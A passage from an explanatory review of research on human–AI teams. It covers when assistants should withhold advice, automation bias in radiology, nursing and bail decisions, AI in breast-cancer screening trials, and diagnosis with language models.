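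Acceptance is also a poor measure of benefit. An over-reliant programmer accepts bad code too, so a filter trained on acceptance may keep showing harmful suggestions. It can also favour trivial ones. When Mozannar and colleagues used a similar model to choose how much of a correct solution to suggest, it often selected only the first few words, because people are more likely to accept a short fragment than a complete solution.

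Information about what the programmer is doing would help predict whether they will accept a suggestion, but an assistant that sees only the code lacks it. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, adding their own descriptions of their activity, such as thinking or checking documentation, raised the accuracy of these predictions from 62% to 84%.

### Language-model assistants

Current chatbots and coding agents can do far more than the systems in these tests, but greater ability doesn't by itself make a model good at judging when not to help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared language models with human helpers who watched students solve brain teasers. The models stepped in on 94% of problems, on average about a quarter of the way through, while the human helpers stepped in on 74%, about three-quarters of the way through. When given fuller context, the models stepped in on about 71%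 of problems and waited until a little past the halfway point. Part of the problem may therefore be that the models lack information about the student, which designers can supply.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied people making a series of personal finance decisions with a language-model adviser. For some participants, the adviser commented on every decision. For others, it skipped some and explained that it advised selectively. The researchers chose the skipped decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from people's reactions to the policy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while the others tended to accept less. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-described experts also became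 more accurate. Whether an assistant should hold back may therefore depend on who is using it.

Withholding even correct advice may help. In the mathematical model of *When not to help* (2025), the AI is never wrong, but its advice improves a decision only if the person is still paying attention to it. If constant advice on easy cases leads people to ignore the assistant, staying silent on those cases could keep their attention for the hard ones.

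AI Consult, the tool used in the Kenyan clinics described earlier, is a selective assistant already in everyday use. According to OpenAI, an early version gave a second opinion only when clinicians asked for one. The later version reads their notes in the background and, according to epocrates, grades its concerns green, yellow or red. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found that clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but it found no significant difference in treatment failures, which ReachMD reports as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Both this trial and the earlier study compared the tool with ordinary care, so they don't show how much the selectivity itself contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the tool with the same model commenting at length on every patient.

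## Whether people can tell when the AI is wrong

If people can recognise an assistant's mistakes and ignore them, there is little reason for it to withhold advice. The other three views also depend on this ability. Assigning each case to either the person or the AI makes most sense if people can't tell good advice from bad. Redesigning the collaboration is meant to help them tell the difference, and even much better tools will make some errors that people have to notice. Average scores can't show whether people have this ability, so the most useful studies score people separately on cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

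### Corrections that disappear with help

Shi and colleagues made this comparison with 3,957 questions from eight data sets, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The questions come from the oversight tasks described earlier, which also include judging whether a chatbot is lying. Unaided groups of three raters scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. Someone who picked the correct answer whenever either the group or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%.

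Other raters answered the same questions with one of two kinds of help. In the first, called Top-N, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose a final answer. The candidates appeared in random order and without the model's confidence in each, so that raters would not simply choose the one it ranked highest.

The other kind, iterative subtask delegation, divides the work. Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones and answered each of those several times. If its answers to a smaller question agreed, it filled in a suggestion that the rater could edit; otherwise it left that question to the rater. It then either split the unresolved questions further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

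| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Dividing the task modestly improved raters' average accuracy. But both divided tasks and candidate answers reduced their accuracy by at least two-fifths on the questions the AI got wrong, where an overseer is most needed. On unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

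These figures give rough values for the two fractions in the four-cell formula, assuming that help changed nothing where the raters and the AI were both right or both wrong. Raters who saw candidate answers gave up about 44% of their right answers when the AI was wrong (h) and took up about 31% of the right answers that only the AI had (r), so they followed the AI more readily when it was wrong. With divided tasks, h was about 40% and r about 52%, so those raters had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. The clinicians in the four unsuccessful teams that Campagner and colleagues examined were better at this, with an h of 14% and an r of 34%, but they were professionals who had answered before seeing any advice.

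Showing alternatives did little to expose a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who chose something from the list, only 11% picked the right candidate on the questions about lying, and 16% on questions about people's preferences between replies. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. In the divided tasks about the world's cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers when they were supposed to supply missing ones.

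Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They recruited people for the three conditions in separate rounds, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also judged whether the model was wrong by the answer it gave when working alone, which was not always the advice on the screen. On two data sets, the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not. One was a set of factual questions on which candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, and poorer advice may explain part of that drop.

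### Choosing an answer by rule

If people can't pick out the AI's mistakes, a rule applied afterwards might choose better between their answers and the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried rules that took the more confident side's answer, used the people's answer whenever the model's confidence was low, or used both sides' confidence to predict which was right. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, statistical adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

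The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. When one of Sonnet's right answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among the raters. Giving raters help didn't solve this. Raters with divided tasks were more confident, so a rule that chose the more confident party picked them more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

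Replacing the raters with another model would have left less to gain from combining answers. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a person's and a model's. Choosing the right answer whenever either member of the pair had it would have given 74.9% accuracy with two models and 78% to 79% with a person and a model. People's independent judgements were therefore useful, but the AI's help made their errors more like its own.

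### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers often plant wrong advice so they can control when the AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

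| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. Experience helped them resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of those scans right. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the least experienced typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

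This experiment compares scans with right and wrong AI suggestions. It doesn't compare readings with and without AI, so the 60-point gap doesn't show how much accuracy inexperienced radiologists lost by using AI, because they might have got some of the 12 scans wrong without it.

A newer experiment removes one of these doubts by using two versions of every case. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. For each case, half the trainees saw a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and half saw a misleading one. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. Advanced trainees did about equally well with both, at 90.7%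 and 89.3%.

The trainees partly noticed when the AI's estimates were misleading. On a five-point scale, the advanced group's typical confidence in the AI fell from 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for misleading ones, while the early-stage group's fell from 4 to 3. The early-stage trainees were therefore somewhat suspicious of the bad advice but often chose the wrong next step anyway, perhaps because they didn't know enough to find a better answer. This experiment had no unaided group either, and reading a description is easier than interpreting a scan.

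Comparisons with unaided readings show that wrong AI advice can make readers less accurate. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI.

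An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked alone, but 39% when they had its help. The sample was very small and the test set deliberately contained many AI errors, but the readers made the same kind of omission error that researchers first described in cockpits.

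Part of the problem is how people take advice in general. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians saw the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Training in AI didn't fully protect physicians either. In one trial, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of it, but those who saw suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who saw unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

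The largest of these medical experiments concerned intensive care. Its researchers published it in *npj Digital Medicine* and summarise it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of an emergency, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings distinguished emergencies from other cases.

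Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On this kind of measure, 100% worse means people are no more worried about emergencies than about other patients, and more than 100% worse means they are more worried about the other patients. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference, another disappointing result for explanations.

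The experiment deliberately tested people on cases where the AI did well, moderately and badly. The most misleading predictions came on cases that nurses handled easily alone, so participants' accuracy had a lot of room to fall. The experiment shows how much harm a single bad prediction can do, but results from the two extremes aren't enough to determine whether a hospital's nurses would do better or worse overall, because that depends on how often the AI makes each kind of prediction.

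### Giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments force people to choose an answer, so they can't show whether advice makes people answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

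The researchers wanted questions that the model would get wrong, so they asked about details that rarely appear in online text, because language models tend to invent such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments, people who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model had produced earlier.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, AI access lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI's advice was almost always wrong and so could add few correct answers, which means people lost about two-thirds of the correct answers they would have given alone. Average confidence, measured in one of the experiments, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

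Paying for accuracy made people more careful. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, participants asked for AI advice less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without AI. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search pages. When participants in that experiment weren't paid for accuracy, they declined to answer 1% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

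It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary use. Someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform can't check the AI's answer from memory, and accepting it would be reasonable if the AI were usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice from an AI that was usually right. Newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly, although all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest. Still, the experiments show that people don't reliably treat an AI's answer to an obscure question as a guess.

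### Judges who override good advice

People can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. Bail decisions are useful for studying this because the stakes are real and the errors occur naturally. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give judges an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

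A judge's decision to keep a defendant in jail is hard to score because nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by studying a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. They could use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

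They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated least risky. This test measures whether judges pick the right people to release, so judges who override the algorithm only because they are more lenient overall do neither better nor worse on it.

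Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked, and used it well. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. After hearing such a case, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on the rate of misconduct. Angelova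 and colleagues rely on estimates of what detained people would have done if released, but they got similar results with several estimation methods.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a different result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 1,900 hearings in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random selection of these, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment to either require cash bail or release the defendant without payment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases where the judge had not seen it and about 25% where the judge had.

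Seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Always following them would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because that would have meant requiring cash from more people who would not have offended. The judge often disagreed with the algorithm, but treating every disagreement as under-reliance would therefore be a mistake.

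The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well an algorithm ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues also penalise an algorithm for recommending cash bail too readily. An algorithm that ranks people well but uses too strict a threshold could pass the first test and fail the second. The two studies also looked at different courts and algorithms.

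Judges who follow a recommendation do not always believe it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) finds that recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, possibly because it changes the consequences a judge could face for such a decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that judges facing re-election follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, while misconduct hardly changes. An assistant that treats every accepted recommendation as a sign of trust would be wrong in both situations.

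Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is consistent with judges rejecting much of the tools' advice, but it doesn't show how much of that advice they should have rejected.

### Planted errors and real ones

The main objection to the experiments on wrong advice is that the errors in them are unlike those people encounter at work. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce. The error rate greatly affects average scores. The figures for inexperienced radiologists imply an overall score of about 62% if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but about 77% if only 5% are.

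The 19.8% they scored on wrong suggestions is less affected by how often the AI errs, since it covers only the cases where the AI was wrong. If errors were rarer, the score would stay the same as long as people behaved the same way, but they may well do worse. Earlier research on automation, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people check an aid less as their trust in it grows. People could therefore be less likely to notice an error from an AI that is wrong once a month than from one that is wrong every third time.

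Planted errors can also overstate the usual harm if they are attached to easy cases, even when people's willingness to follow them is realistic. Real AI errors tend to occur where people struggle too. In the data of Shi and colleagues, unaided raters scored 36.7% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and about 76% on those it got right. If wrong advice made people drop half of their right answers, they would lose 40 points on cases where they would score 80% alone, but about 18 points on cases where they would score 37%.

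But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The misleading cancer risks that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed to trainees differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and most trainees trusted them less. A real system is more likely to be wrong about a confusing case, where its answer looks plausible. Experiments with planted errors are good evidence that people, including experts, often follow wrong advice, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy people lose in daily work.

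Fewer studies examine an AI's own errors on a realistic set of cases, and their results are milder. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to sort 115 throat biopsies into four grades, from normal tissue to invasive cancer, with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. Adding up the reported errors for each grade gives an overall accuracy of about 64% for the pathologists alone, 64% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. The pathologists and AI therefore achieved complementarity, although the AI was wrong more often than in the mammography experiment.

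AI also helped with the most dangerous cases. In 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the eight pathologists missed the cancer about 54 times without AI and 35 times with it. But in five readings, a pathologist using AI missed a cancer they had found without it. Real advice caused some errors here, though it prevented several times as many.

Those misses might have been avoidable. All the cancers that both the AI and a pathologist missed were on six slides, which had flaws such as crushed tissue or showed the cancer in an unusual form. The AI had labelled its confidence as low on all six. Among pathologists who saw these labels, specialists either rejected the AI's answer or made a less serious mistake, while less experienced colleagues accepted answers that were badly wrong.

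## Whether the losses appear in medical practice

The pathologists in that experiment judged real biopsies, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Doctors in clinics see disease far less often than participants in most experiments, and the AI may sort cases or replace a colleague as well as give advice. Breast cancer screening is the best test of whether the losses still occur under these conditions. Clinics have adopted computer help for it twice, first around 2000 and again in the 2020s, and researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of women. Most of these studies compare assisted radiologists with unassisted ones, so they can show whether the team does worse than the radiologist alone, but seldom whether it does worse than the better of the two.

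### The first computer aids for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist then decides whether each spot needs further tests. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and early results were encouraging. Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* describes a study of 12,860 women at a centre in Texas. Radiologists read each mammogram without the marks, then immediately read it again with them. They found 41 cancers without the marks and 8 more with them, and the share of women they called back for further tests (the recall rate) rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

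This design could hardly have revealed a loss. The radiologists made their own reading before they saw the software's marks, so the marks could help them find more cancers but were unlikely to make them dismiss any they had already found. In everyday use, a radiologist who expects the software to mark problems may look less carefully at unmarked areas.

A test with selected cases also found a benefit, but with more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. CAD raised the share of readings that identified the cancer from 32.2% to 42.1%, and recalls of women without cancer from 16.9% to 23.9%. About a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with roughly five in a thousand at an ordinary screening. If the same changes occurred among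 1,000 screened women, five of whom had cancer, radiologists would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more women without cancer.

Higher insurance payments helped CAD spread. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

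CAD had disappointing results in ordinary practice. At seven American facilities that introduced it between 1998 and 2002, biopsies rose by about 20% and the share of healthy women radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, while the number of cancers they found hardly changed.

Those facilities used film, and their radiologists were new to the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

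There was also some evidence that radiologists did worse with CAD than alone. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, since this was a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD on harder mammograms. But the result fits earlier findings that radiologists overlook visible cancers more often when CAD fails to mark them.

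CAD also made so many false marks that radiologists had little reason to take each new one seriously. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

CAD looked better as a substitute for a second reader. Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. The trial had no group with one unaided reader, so it doesn't show how much CAD contributed.

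### Modern AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence on modern AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist.

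| | Screening with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, recall rates were similar, at 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

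Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter because finding more cancers helps most if it prevents dangerous ones from appearing later. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers. This could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did.

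Radiologists with AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 in the other group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers therefore seem unlikely to have appeared within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

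Finding such cancers also raises the share of cancers caught at screening. If AI had only caught 11 more of the double-reading group's 355 cancers at screening instead of between screenings, that share would have risen to 273 of 355, or 77%, rather than the actual 80.5%. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI found no loss compared with two radiologists working without AI. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the combined team could still have done worse than the AI alone.

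The German PRAIM study tested a different arrangement. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the mammograms of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, and either could use the AI. It tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal that the AI had found highly suspicious, the AI then gave a warning and showed the location of the suspicious area.

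This "safety net" is the kind of selective assistant that supporters of holding back recommend. Radiologists saw only 2,233 warnings in 260,739 examinations with AI. They accepted about half of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer, or one for every 11 warnings shown. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but radiologists had far fewer false alarms to dismiss than with CAD.

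After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the groups were not alike. Before adjustment, the rates per 1,000 women were 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls with AI, and 6.0 cancers and 38.4 recalls without it. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results, but this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

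More than half of the estimated increase consisted of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. CAD was also associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ but not of invasive cancer, so a higher detection rate alone is weak evidence that women benefit.

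PRAIM offers some support for letting the AI decide easy cases. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms with this tag. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower, but the screening would have missed those 20 cancers. A programme would have to weigh them against the almost 1,900 needless recalls it would avoid.

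### Advising a reader or replacing one

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, combines MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions. One of them, from South Korea, came closest to the old use of CAD, with software advising a single radiologist. The meta-analysis reports that detection in this study was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. So advising a single reader can improve detection when the software is good enough.

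In the other study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI read the mammograms independently. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see its results, so its mistakes could not influence their first reading. Radiologists then discussed the mammograms it rated as suspicious, even if neither of the first two readers had flagged them. One radiologist plus the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. The radiologist and the AI together appear to have found at least as many cancers as the AI alone, but these figures don't include false alarms.

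In two randomised trials of colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in more patients when software marked possible growths on the live video. In the first trial, which Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it, among 685 patients. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Doctors can check a mark by looking again at the same spot, which may be why the advice helps. The first trial's gain came mainly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

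### Two recent experiments with different results

Experiments on recorded scans remain useful because they can compare how different readers use the same AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read the full set without AI, then again with AI after a month's break.

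| Radiologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior trainees | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Senior trainees | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| Consultants | 82.3% | 83.9% |

The trainees' gains were statistically significant, but the consultants' gain was not. Because the unaided reading always came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice or from having seen the images before.

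Trainees did better with the AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI alone. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as in the chest X-ray experiment, the AI alone scored 0.93, while assisted trainees scored between 0.86 and 0.89. A hospital that looked only at the trainees' improvement would think the collaboration was working well.

In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) found no gain from AI assistance. Six doctors read prostate scans from 100 patients, 26 of whom had a cancer serious enough to matter. The doctors scored 0.86 without AI and 0.87 with it, on the same scale.

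The doctors saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own rating, and they changed the standard suspicion rating in only 35 of 600 readings. They lowered a high rating in 15 readings, including 5 where the patient had serious cancer, and raised a low rating in 8, including only 1 where the patient had serious cancer. By this count, 12 of these 23 changes were in the wrong direction. The AI neither helped nor harmed much, because the doctors rarely followed it and gained nothing on balance when they did. Singapore's radiologists read with AI in a separate session a month later, so their first answers influenced them less.

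### Diagnosis with language models

When reading a mammogram, the radiologist and the software both have the complete image. With a chatbot, the user also has to describe the case, which can introduce further errors.

In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The comparison with the model alone is uneven because the researchers gave it the whole case and a prompt they had prepared, whereas the doctors decided for themselves what to ask. Still, most of the doctors would probably have done better by copying the case into the chatbot and accepting its answer.

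An Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues found a larger gap among members of the public. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and others used any source they liked, such as a search engine. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the people who chose their own sources.

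People often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they did not always adopt the right condition when the model suggested it. Moderate losses at these two steps can combine into a large one. Suppose people describe a case well enough for the model to name the right condition 70% of the time, and recognise it as right in half of those cases. They will then get the right answer from the model in only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of cases, however well the model does with a complete description.

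Both experiments used models that are well out of date. But those models already did very well alone, so a better score on complete cases would not have closed the gap. Newer models could help more by asking about missing symptoms and by making clear which of their suggestions is most likely.

A different design may recover some of the lost accuracy. Doctors did better with the AI critic that Everett and colleagues tested than without AI. Clinicians in Kenya also made fewer errors with a tool that read their notes automatically, so they didn't have to decide what to ask it. These results don't isolate the effect of the design, because the users, models and tasks also differed.

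### Why the results differ

The quality of the AI explains part of the difference between CAD and modern screening. An AI that does well in testing may also do worse in a new hospital. Sánchez describes an AI, already in use at hospitals, for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It scored only 0.63 in an independent test, where guessing would score 0.5. Google's mammography AI caught 54.1% of cancers on past images from Britain's National Health Service, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the AI at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold at which it marked a scan as suspicious.

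Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 was far more accurate than the doctors who gained almost nothing from it. The AI's role matters too. In MASAI, much of the benefit came from using the AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, which saves work even if a radiologist ignores every mark on the image. In PRAIM, radiologists gave their own answer first and then saw very few warnings. Under both arrangements, wrong advice has fewer chances to replace a right answer than when software comments on every case. This may be why the screening results don't show the large drops in accuracy caused by planted errors.

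The effect of training is less clear. The radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, and ecancer reports that the results may not apply to less experienced ones. In the Singapore study, however, trainees gained the most, and none of the radiologists had used AI for mammograms before. Experience in reading scans is also different from training in the use of AI. Knowable Magazine cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which more than a quarter of physicians had received no training in AI. Many clinics may therefore lack the preparation that trial participants receive.

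Finally, studies can disagree because they measure different things. Most count cancers found or correct decisions, which change more readily than patients' health. This may be why the randomised trial of the Kenyan tool found better decisions but no clear change in treatment failures. When only about 2% of treatments fail, better decisions can prevent only a few failures, and a trial with thousands of patients could easily miss either that benefit or a small increase in harm.

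## Whether writing and open-ended work are different

The screening studies mostly scored decisions that were either right or wrong. Much everyday work with AI, such as writing an advertisement, a letter or a report, has no single right answer. In the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better on creative tasks than on decisions, although their average gain on creative tasks over the better of the human or the AI alone could have been zero.

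### Why a draft may be easier to use than a decision

A writer can keep the opening of an AI's draft and replace its weak ending, whereas a doctor who sees an AI's verdict on a scan can only accept or reject it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro explains that generative AI is better suited to collaboration than earlier systems because it lets people draft, edit and rework a text repeatedly.

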